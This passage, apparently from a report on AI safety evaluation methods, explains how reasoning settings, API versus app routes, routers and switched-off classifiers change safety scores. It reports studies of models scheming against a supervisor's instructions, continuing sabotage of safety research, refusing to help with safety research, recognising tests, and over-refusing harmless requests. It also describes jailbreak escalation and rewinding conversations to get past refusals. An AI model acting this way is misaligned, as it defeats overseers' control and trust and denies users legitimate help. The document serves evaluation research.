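Comparing models at their best-scoring settings favours those with more settings. Suppose a model is equally safe at five levels and each measured score has a standard error of one point. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points above the true value on average. The score of a model with only one level, such as GPT-5 Pro, is not inflated in this way. Testers can remove most of this bias by choosing the level on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

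A model's safest reasoning setting may also be the wrong one to test. A criminal using the API can choose the effort level, so the model's least safe level matters most for misuse. In a prompt injection attack, the company that built the agent chooses the level, and the attacker usually can't change it. No single setting was safest across all of Opus 4.8's agent tests, because thinking made it safer in coding but less safe in the browser.

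Testing every reasoning setting avoids having to choose one in advance. The tester can plot each model's safety against the tokens it used and see whether one model is safer throughout or the lines cross. In Anthropic's coding test, five effort levels would mean 40,000 attempts per model instead of 8,000. Testing only the lowest, default and highest levels would take fewer attempts, but it could miss a peak in attack success between them. In OpenAI's arithmetic test, for example, attacks worked best after a small amount of thinking.

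## The API, consumer apps and agent products

On the API, a tester can choose the model and, within limits, how much reasoning it does. In a consumer app, the company often makes both choices, and the app adds tools, memory and account rules that a bare API call lacks. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) treats the two routes as separate systems built on one model.

| | Bare API | Consumer app |
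|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer names it | The company may choose it, or switch it during a conversation |
| System prompt | None, unless the developer writes one | The company's own |
| Reasoning | The developer can usually set it | Depends on the user's plan and menu choice |
| Tools | Only those the developer connects | Often include web browsing |
| Memory | None, unless the developer adds it | May draw on the user's earlier conversations |
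| Account | Belongs to the developer | Belongs to the user, and may have age restrictions |
| Filters | Depend on the provider and the cloud host | The company's own, and mostly undisclosed |

### Which model answers

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a program called a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". Smaller models took over when a user reached a usage limit. On the API, developers got the reasoning models directly, so tests of "GPT-5" on the API and in ChatGPT could be tests of different models.

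The difference matters for safety. OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests about non-violent crime, and the reasoning model gave a safe response 99.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the fast model. If the router sends a share r of such requests to the reasoning model, the rate of unsafe responses in ChatGPT is

r × 0.5% + (1 − r) × 6.6%

If r is 10%, the rate is 6.0%, and if r is 50%, it is about 3.6%. A test of the reasoning model on the API would give 0.5%. The formula assumes that the router's choice is unrelated to how dangerous a request is, which is unlikely, but it shows how much a product's score can depend on the router. OpenAI also kept retraining the router on users' behaviour, so r could change while both models stayed the same.

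OpenAI has since removed much of this switching. Its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes an Instant option that could still pass complex requests to a reasoning mode. According to its help page for the GPT-6 models, Instant no longer does this on the Plus and Pro plans, even if the user asks it to think harder. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes the same change for organisations, except those that have set up specialised medical routing.

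ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, and a test made up of harmful or distressing requests is more likely to trigger that switch than a test of general ability. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) notes that researchers can't test this kind of routing at scale through the API.

The user's plan also affects which model answers. Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they press the Think button, while the thinking levels on higher plans go up to GPT-6 Sol and beyond. Defaults can also differ within a plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work may see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium reasoning among their default presets, where others see GPT-6.1 Sol at light reasoning. Reporting only that a test used ChatGPT's default settings therefore doesn't identify the model.

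### Tools, memory and accounts

ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, while many API requests run without it. Browsing can correct a model's mistakes, but it also exposes the model to prompt injection. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a protection that let ChatGPT open only stored copies of web pages once it had read data from a connected service, such as the user's email, so that a hidden instruction couldn't send the data to a live website. A company that connects its own browsing tool to the API may have to build a similar protection itself.

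Steel and colleagues found that all four apps they tested had memory features, most of them on by default. They started with new accounts but couldn't open one for every conversation, so an earlier attack could have influenced a later one, though they found no sign of this in the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues kept conversations separate by using ChatGPT's temporary chats. Both sets of tests resemble a first visit more than months of use. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this with their design.

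The length of a conversation can also change a comparison. Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted into conspiracy theories or delusions. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both tested in ChatGPT, suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often towards the end. A test of four or five turns would therefore have favoured GPT-4o, the older model.

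Account rules also create differences between users of the same app. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the time of day they use it. Users the system classifies as minors, or whose age it can't determine, get restricted settings, which adults can lift with a live selfie or an identity document. A tester's new account has little history, so it might get the restricted settings when an older account wouldn't. Anthropic limits claude.ai to adults, while Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13, with extra filters.

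Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also depend on the account. Anthropic counts high-risk dual-use security requests as harmful at its general access level, so a request that fails from an ordinary account may succeed from one with wider access.

### Filters on the API and in the cloud

The filters on a bare API call differ between providers. Steel and colleagues report that Google's Gemini API runs a child-safety classifier by default, while OpenAI offers moderation as a separate service that developers have to call. Developers can also add open classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. Neither Meta nor Google discloses whether it uses its classifier in its own chatbot.

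Filters can interfere with grading as well as testing. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) wanted Gemini to help judge chatbots' responses to sensitive statements. The Gemini API blocked every judging request on safety grounds, so they had to use other judges.

Many companies buy models through a cloud reseller, which may add its own filters. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues accessed OpenAI's and xAI's models through Microsoft Azure, and Anthropic's and Meta's through Amazon Bedrock. They compared a sample of Bedrock's replies with replies from Anthropic's own API to check that Bedrock wasn't adding a filter. They report no such check for Azure. Steel and colleagues used OpenRouter, a broker that can send a request either to the developer's own servers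 or to another host.

The same model can behave differently on two endpoints of one company's API. The post *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write ungrammatically. It did so through OpenAI's Chat Completions endpoint but not through the newer Responses endpoint, and the researchers at first concluded that the training had failed. They suggest evaluating fine-tuned models on both.

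### Claude's long conversations on two surfaces

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 include long conversations about elections and about suicide and self-harm, with simulated users like those in the child safety tests. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. The changes come from rounded scores, and their margins of error assume that the errors in the two scores are independent.

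| Model | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai | Change | Elections, API | Elections, claude.ai | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | +21 (± 13) | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) | 0 (± 6) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | +27 (± 12) | 91% (± 4) | 87% (± 4) | −4 (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) | +38 (± 15) | 88% (± 6) | 91% (± 5) | +3 (± 8) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not offered | – | 93% (± 5) | not offered | – |
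| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) | +24 (± 12) | 90% (± 4) | 93% (± 3) | +3 (± 5) |

In self-harm conversations, every model offered on claude.ai did much better there than on the API, and each gain is larger than its margin of error. Of the four models with both scores, Fable 5 has the lowest on the API and the highest on claude.ai. The margins are too wide to be sure of either position, but a reader's impression of the model would reverse depending on which set of scores they saw.

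In election conversations, the models scored about the same on claude.ai as through the API. Sonnet 5 scored 4 points lower on claude.ai and Opus 4.8 scored 3 points higher, both within the margin of error. The election test has only 120 conversations per model, 10 for each of 12 scenarios. There was also less room for improvement, since the API scores were already around 90%. Anthropic had rewritten the claude.ai instructions on self-harm just before the launch and reports no such change for elections, which probably explains part of the contrast with the self-harm results.

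Mythos 5 has no claude.ai scores, and no product combines it with the claude.ai system prompt. But it has the same weights as Fable 5, and these tests left out the real-time safeguards that separate the two products, so Fable 5's 96% is a fair guess at what Mythos 5 would score with that prompt.

Anthropic encourages developers who use the API to add safeguards comparable to its system prompt if their users may include minors, bad actors or people in distress. If a company doesn't follow this advice, the API column better reflects how its product will behave.

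### What independent tests found

In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide. They put each question to each chatbot 100 times in the app and 100 times through an API with no system prompt, for a total of 30,000 responses. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. An AI judge decided whether each response was direct, and it agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 300. Overall, 77.4% of API responses and 62.2% of app responses were direct.

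The averages don't show the large differences between models. The table adds up the published results for individual questions in the two riskiest groups and gives the share of direct responses.

| Chatbot | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | under 1% | 6% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 48% | 0% | 95% | 61% |
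| Gemini (3 Flash Preview) | 16% | 14% | 65% | 85% |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 43% | 3% | 99% | 18% |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 17% | under 1% | 80% | 38% |

On the very-high-risk questions, Claude answered more often than any other model on the API but never answered in the app. ChatGPT answered least often on the API but second most often in the app, behind Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok both ran on Azure for the API tests, and Grok answered 43% of the time, so Azure's filters could explain ChatGPT's low API rate only if they treated the two models differently.

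The ranking depends on very few questions. Three of the six very-high-risk questions were about how to make sure an attempt succeeds, and the chatbots almost never answered those on either route. The other three questions produced nearly all the differences, so the ranking might have changed with a different three.

A direct answer isn't always worse. When someone said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok always answered directly on the API and never in the app. Some of the app's replies may have been adequate, because replies that only refer the person to a crisis line count as indirect, but a low rate of direct answers to that question is hardly a sign of safety.

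Lipphardt and colleagues also concluded that apps are stricter than the API, but on weaker evidence. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the app and the API, and asked judges which response in each pair was more restricted. For the ChatGPT pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the app's response in 78 and the API's in 5, while GPT-4o picked the app's in 18 and the API's in 13. Human raters picked the app's in 3 and the API's in 1, and saw no difference in the other 96. Only Claude's verdicts show a difference too large to be explained by chance. The GPT-5 comparison may also mix two models, because ChatGPT's router could send prompts to the fast one.

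In long conversations, a model can behave worse on the API than in the consumer app, or better. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations, using 14 opening messages with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, in ChatGPT and on the API. Two research assistants rated every response for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour on the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. On the API, it must have shown about six times as much or more, so an API test would have overstated the improvement for ChatGPT users.

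To match the models, Kirgis and colleagues used the API versions that OpenAI provides specifically to reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour, but the API and ChatGPT results still differed. However, each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the raters agreed only moderately. The API version of GPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025 it showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and by October the ratio had reversed.

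Steel and colleagues tested harder attacks. An AI attacker began each conversation with a harmless topic and moved step by step towards a harmful request within 20 turns. The requests covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill, in English and French. For each route, the table gives the share of 60 conversations that ended with the chatbot fully complying.

| Product | API | App | Model in the app |
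|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% (GPT-5.3-chat) | 38% | GPT-5.3-mini 93%, GPT-5.5 7% |
| Gemini | 62% (3.5 Flash) | 67% | 3.5 Flash 60%, 3.1 Flash Lite 40% |
| Claude | 2% (Haiku 4.5) | 7% | Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% | not disclosed |

For Gemini and Claude, the difference between the app and the API is within chance. Claude's 2% and 7% are one and four conversations, respectively. ChatGPT's app looks clearly safer than its API, but it mostly ran a smaller model. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both convincing and specific, so a weaker model could have scored better by writing vaguer answers. Running GPT-5.3-mini on the API would have helped separate the effect of the model from the effect of the app. The mismatch also casts some doubt on Cantor and colleagues' table, which assumes that each app ran the model named beside it.

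Meta AI's 5% may be misleading for a different reason. Its app blocked 87% of the conversations outright, mostly at the harmless opening messages. An app that refused to discuss school stress or immigration policy at all would resist all of these attacks. Steel and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal because they expect competition between companies to discourage it.

Repeating an attack often changed the result. In 27% of the combinations of product, route, language and target, some attempts succeeded and others failed. When Google replaced the Flash model during the study, the overall success rate on the API rose only from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks on self-harm targets fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying targets rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

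### Agent products

An agent product adds its own instructions and tools, and the harm may be an action instead of an answer. Anthropic tested its models in Claude Code with the product's usual system prompt and tools, but without any further safeguards Anthropic might apply in deployment. It ran 61 malicious and 61 legitimate or dual-use security requests ten times each. The table also includes the test of 112 malicious computer tasks, which cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

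| Model | Claude Code: malicious requests refused | Claude Code: other requests completed | Computer use: harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Opus 5 refused least often in Claude Code and most often in computer use. The order in Claude Code is uncertain, because the 3.4-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is only about two of the 61 requests. Sonnet 5 also completed far fewer of the legitimate requests. The gap in computer use is larger, at 9 points, but the two tests cover different subjects, so the reversal could come from the requests as easily as from the product. Sending the same requests to both products and directly to the API would show how each product changes the refusal rate.

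### Consumers, developers and attackers

App tests come closest to what the public sees, and OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT each week. But they describe one kind of account at one time. Steel and colleagues tested the models that a free account received, and a paying customer might have received different ones.

API tests are more useful to companies that build products, though a product may behave better or worse than the bare model. Cantor and colleagues expect products with their own system prompts to fall somewhere between the API and the app. Steel and colleagues describe the API's safety as a minimum that every product built on it inherits. Neither is always true, because a developer's instructions can make a model less safe, as the prompt that encouraged tool use did for five of the six models in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. OpenAI trains its models to put its own system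 messages above a developer's instructions, which limits but doesn't rule out the damage a developer can do.

Companion chatbots are a particular worry. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025) reports Ryan Brewster and colleagues' audit of 25 consumer chatbots. All the general assistants had content policies on self-harm, compared with 46.7% of the companion chatbots. The audit covered only consumer products, so it can't show whether the weakness lies in the underlying models or in what the companies built around them.

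Someone with harmful intentions can choose between the routes, so the relevant score is the worst one among those open to them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Cantor and colleagues' tests, that is the API's 48%, not the app's 0%. For ChatGPT, it is the app's 6%. The API also gives an attacker more control, because every request carries the whole conversation, so the attacker can delete a refusal and try again from an earlier point. Anthropic allows for this in its tests of cyber safeguards, where an automated attacker gets 400 calls, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind in this way. Steel and colleagues turned rewinding off on both routes to keep the comparison even, so their API figures probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

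## Tests with safeguards switched off

When a classifier blocks a request, the tester doesn't find out how the model would have responded. Developers and government institutes therefore often switch off external safeguards before testing.

Researchers switch safeguards off for different reasons, and each reason limits what the score can show. Those who study a model's tendencies, such as whether it lies under pressure, want to see the model's own choices. Those who measure capability want every task to run to the end, because a classifier can make a strong model look weak, as it did with Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. Others estimate the worst case by assuming that some attacker will eventually get past the filters and asking how much the model would then help that attacker.

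### What testers remove

The mildest method of removing safeguards is for the developer to give a tester access without classifiers, leaving only the refusals trained into the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this way, as it describes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Such a test shows how the core model behaves, but not how often a member of the public would get the same answer. It may also understate what the model can do, because the model can still refuse.

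A helpful-only model, which rarely refuses requests, removes most of that obstacle. Anthropic used one to test whether Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks, which alone would have left open whether it was unwilling or unable to do them. The helpful-only version fell well short of the capability needed. Its failure is better evidence that jailbreaking the released model wouldn't produce a working campaign either, provided that Anthropic gave the helpful-only version good enough tools and enough attempts.

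A success would have been harder to interpret. It would have shown that the model had the ability, but the public can't use the helpful-only version, and the released model has its own refusals and classifiers. Helpful-only results are also weak evidence of how honest or cautious the released model is, because the training that separates the two versions changes those traits.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, and states that the card's other evaluations include them unless it specifies otherwise. In that passage, "safeguards" seems to cover refusal training, but in the card's prompt injection results it means probes and classifiers. Someone who took the general statement literally might wrongly think that the child safety scores reflect Anthropic's real-time probes.

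Testers and attackers can both download an open-weight model and run it without anyone's permission. Attackers can also remove its refusals, for example by abliteration (editing the weights so that the model stops refusing). CAISI left the trained refusals in place and tried only prompts, so it treats its results on open models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them. Tests on the downloaded weights show how the model behaves for a company that hosts it, but not for customers using the developer's own app or API.

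Outside testers can test a closed model without its classifiers only if the developer agrees. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK government's AI Security Institute examine Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government institute can always test an open model eventually, so its published comparisons may cover open models more completely than closed ones.

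### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Of the OpenAI models, only o3 and o4-mini reason before answering. All six models are now old, but few comparisons between companies describe their settings as openly.

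OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the other's tests. OpenAI doesn't specify which ones. Because only some were relaxed, the tests covered something between the core model and the deployed system. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public API, usually with reasoning on, and labelled its additional runs with reasoning off "no thinking".

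OpenAI declined to call this an "apples-to-apples" comparison because it had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own much better. It also warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions. It wanted to find out what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt, not to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's half of the exercise relied on simulated high-stakes situations, often with many turns. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Some of their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs. Because the filters were relaxed, these answers show that the models were willing to help, but not whether a ChatGPT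 user would have received the same instructions.

### Results that depended on reasoning

In one test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away the answer. Simulated users then tried to talk the model into revealing it. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did very well, and so did Sonnet 4 with thinking off, which beat Opus 4 with thinking on by a wide margin.

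Those two Claude results differ in both the model and the reasoning setting, so they aren't enough on their own to show that reasoning did any harm. OpenAI adds that in one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did better with reasoning off than on. If that scenario is the tutor test, as seems likely, the setting explains at least part of the difference. Whether Claude or o3 appears to be the safer tutor depends on which Claude run is compared.

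OpenAI also tested for scheming, which here meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. It designed the 13 agent scenarios with Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems. In one, the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then reaches a point where using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the scheming rates.

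Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than with reasoning off. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, while o4-mini schemed about as often as Opus 4 with reasoning on. The average covers only 13 scenarios, so a model that always schemed in one and never in the others would score 7.7%, the same as a model that schemed 7.7% of the time in every scenario. Because those two models would need very different fixes, OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

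### A feature that only one side had

OpenAI's API lets a company give instructions in a *developer message*, which ranks below OpenAI's own system-level rules but above the user's messages. In the tutor test, adding one raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. OpenAI left those scores out of the main comparison because Claude has no equivalent, and gave every model its instructions in a system message. It also dropped the developer-message versions of a test in which users try to extract a secret from the model's instructions.

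Leaving out the developer message makes the settings more alike, but it tests OpenAI's models without a protection that customers can use. A company building a tutor on GPT-4.1 would want the score with the message, since it can use the message at no extra cost. Including it, however, would have given OpenAI's models a second layer of instructions that Claude didn't have. OpenAI published the extra scores separately, so readers can see how much the choice matters. The message raised GPT-4.1's score a great deal, while o3 was already close to the maximum without it.

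### Tests built against one company's models

Most of the tests had been used with OpenAI's models before. To check whether a model follows its system message when a user pushes against it, OpenAI replayed conversations that human red-teamers had written while attacking particular OpenAI models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3. OpenAI says this is to be expected because the attacks were aimed at its own models.

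Another weakness of a replay is that the red-teamer wrote each message in response to the original model's last reply, and Claude may have replied differently. Someone attacking Claude directly could have followed up on its actual replies and would probably have found more failures. The Claude scores are therefore best read as resistance to attacks written for another model.

The scoring also had a flaw that affected every model. One system message told the model to speak only in poems, and a user described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave emergency advice. The test counted this as a failure, although OpenAI regards it as the right behaviour.

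OpenAI had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models too, starting with o3-mini. This should have favoured Claude, yet OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Either the scenarios caught tendencies that both companies' models share, or Claude would have done worse on scenarios that weren't developed against OpenAI's models. The results don't show which explanation is right.

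The mix of attacks in the tutor test could have decided the ranking. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority and sympathy, such as a message from a programme director or a request on behalf of a blind student, but was more vulnerable to claims that the tutoring rules had changed partway through the conversation. o3 showed the opposite pattern. A test with more messages of one type would have favoured one model, and the total score would not show this.

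### When the grader creates the gap

OpenAI also used a version of StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test. It gave the models about 20 variations of each of 60 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as translations into another language or versions combined with distracting instructions. An AI grader scored how harmful each response was. The published score, called goodness@0.1, covers only the worst 10% of the results, like the jailbreak score that Zaremba and colleagues used.

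Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the difference. The grader tended to make mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of refusing it outright, which the Claude models did more often. In one example, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to exclude families with babies, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, but the grader marked its answer as a failure.

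A score based on the worst responses magnifies such errors. Suppose a model answers all 20 variations of a question safely, and the grader wrongly marks each answer as fully harmful with some small probability. The worst 10% is two answers, so

expected score = 1 − ½ × P(one error) − P(two or more errors)

If the errors are independent, this perfectly safe model scores about 0.90 when the grader is wrong 1% of the time and about 0.55 when the grader is wrong 5% of the time. Two equally safe models could therefore get very different scores if one phrases its refusals in a way that the grader misjudges slightly more often.

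Not all of the differences came from the grader's errors. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored clearly lower even after allowing for them, and the Claude models were more vulnerable than o3 to a simple trick in which the user asks how people did something harmful in the past. Asked about the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both gave a historical list. OpenAI counts this as a failure, but a company with different rules might accept some of those answers as history. The test measured all six models against OpenAI's policies, which only OpenAI's models had been trained to follow.

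### Questions without a browser

The comparison of factual accuracy depended on whether the models could browse the web. With browsing off, OpenAI tested whether they would invent facts about real people and whether they could answer short factual questions. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, and they gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

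On the short questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Suppose two models are each right on half the questions they answer. One answers 30 out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the other answers 96 and gets 48 right and 48 wrong. The first is better if we count errors, and the second is better if we count correct answers. The similar ratios also suggest that the Claude models gained little accuracy by skipping questions. If they had mainly skipped questions they would have got wrong, they should have been more accurate on the rest than a model with similar knowledge that answered nearly everything.

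OpenAI reports that all the models do so well with browsing on that the test becomes almost trivial. OpenAI suggests that they struggle without a browser because their developers train them to expect one. Many users of consumer apps rarely encounter the no-browser setup, so those results are more relevant to a company that calls the API without connecting a search tool.

### UK AISI's tests of Opus 5

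UK AISI controlled more of the settings when it tested Opus 5 before release. It ran every model at a temperature of 1.0, with xhigh reasoning and no external classifiers, and it could read the models' full reasoning. It also reran the older models instead of reusing their earlier scores. Anthropic's system card reproduces UK AISI's findings.

UK AISI tested whether a model working as an AI research agent would sabotage safety research. For the second column, UK AISI gave the model a record of work in which the model appeared to have already begun undermining the research, then counted how often it actively continued. None of the sabotage in the table was spontaneous. The last column shows how often the model could tell real usage data from a synthetic imitation when asked to choose between them. Guessing would give 50%.

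| Model | Partly refused to help with safety research | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output didn't match | Told real use from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% |
| Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 72% |

With the classifiers on, some of the results listed for Opus 5 would have come from Opus 4.8, because Opus 5's safeguards can pass flagged requests to it. The refusal rates would also have combined the model's own refusals with requests blocked by a filter. With the classifiers off, Mythos 5 continued sabotage in 13.6% of cases and Opus 5 in 2 of 1,482 (0.1%). That gap is far too large to be chance, so it must come from the models.

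Rerunning the older models also mattered because UK AISI had written new prompts that made all the models better at recognising its tests. If it had compared Opus 5's 95% with the older models' scores on the old prompts, part of the gain from the new prompts would have looked like greater awareness in Opus 5.

The one remaining mismatch was that UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 5 but the released versions of the other models, so Opus 5's results don't reflect any later training. Switching off classifiers doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. All five models could do so when asked, and UK AISI can't be sure that their good behaviour would carry over to real work.

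The settings were easier to match because every model came from Anthropic. The effort levels had the same names, Anthropic could turn off the classifiers for every model, and no model had an instruction layer that the others lacked. The results don't show how Opus 5 compares with a model from OpenAI or Google. They also don't show what a customer would experience, because the customer's version has classifiers and may run at a lower effort level.

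### Chinese open models and American APIs

CAISI has published several comparisons of Chinese and American models. Most of the Chinese models have been open-weight and most of the American ones closed, so the two groups usually differ in hosting and safeguards as well as training.

| Chinese model and date of report | How the Chinese model ran | How the American models ran | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
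| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Weights run locally | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open gpt-oss; the summary gives no filter settings | Jailbreaks and agent hijacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | The summary doesn't specify | The summary doesn't specify | Political censorship only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Weights on GPUs in the cloud, maximum thinking | Xhigh or max reasoning; the summary gives no filter settings | None |
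| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Weights on CAISI's own cloud servers, no added safeguards | Cloud APIs, with external safeguards off for capability tests and on for safety tests | Harmful requests, exploit development and agent hijacking |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | A selective set of tests because of its hosting | External safeguards off | Whether safeguards stopped cyber tasks |

In the 2025 comparison, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models locally, without using the developers' APIs. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their weights aren't public.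 They must have run on their developers' or a cloud company's servers, with whatever filters applied there.

Filters probably don't explain most of the 86-point gap. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks. If gpt-oss was among them, an American model with no external filter was about as resistant as the closed ones. Comparing DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss alone, all run locally, would have settled the question.

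The language of a test can affect its results as much as where the model is hosted. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### GLM-5.2 with nothing around it

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes its test configurations in the most detail. For the safety tests, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same external safeguards as their public versions, including any specialised classifiers. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models had no external safeguards, as they would if a company downloaded the weights and ran them without adding any.

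GLM-5.2 did well in some of these tests despite that disadvantage. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also resisted all 31 public attacks designed to hijack an agent through emails, calendar events and documents. Both results must come from the model itself. When an automated attacker tailored its attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American ones. The American models' advantage could come from better training, better filters, or both.

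The gap in biology is harder to attribute. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models. But when Weidener and colleagues tested Claude models on protein design, Anthropic's API returned most of the refusals as filtered content, which suggests that classifiers were responsible for many of the refusals for at least one of the companies in CAISI's comparison. CAISI didn't measure how often the American models would have answered with their classifiers off, though it probably could have, since it had unguarded versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests.

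There is still a good case for CAISI's choice. A company that self-hosts GLM-5.2 gets no classifier unless it installs one, and an attacker who downloads the weights won't install one. American companies include external safeguards in what they sell. CAISI's comparison describes these products fairly, but it doesn't show that differences in training account for the whole gap.

### One benchmark, safeguards on and off

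CAISI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, to measure both capability and safeguards. To measure capability, it ran the American models without external safeguards. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the possible points, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. To measure safeguards, it ran 10 of the tasks with the public versions' protections on and recorded how long each model worked before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the 10 tasks.

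Someone who read only the capability scores might conclude that Opus 4.8 is nearly twice as useful to an attacker as GLM-5.2. For an ordinary user, this depends on how much of the work gets past the safeguards. If a share s of Opus 4.8's work got through, and points were a fair measure of help, it would offer as much as GLM-5.2 when

s × 38.1 = 21.4

or s = 56%. Below that, the weaker open model would be more useful. The real threshold is probably higher, because blocking one essential step can ruin an attack that was otherwise almost finished.

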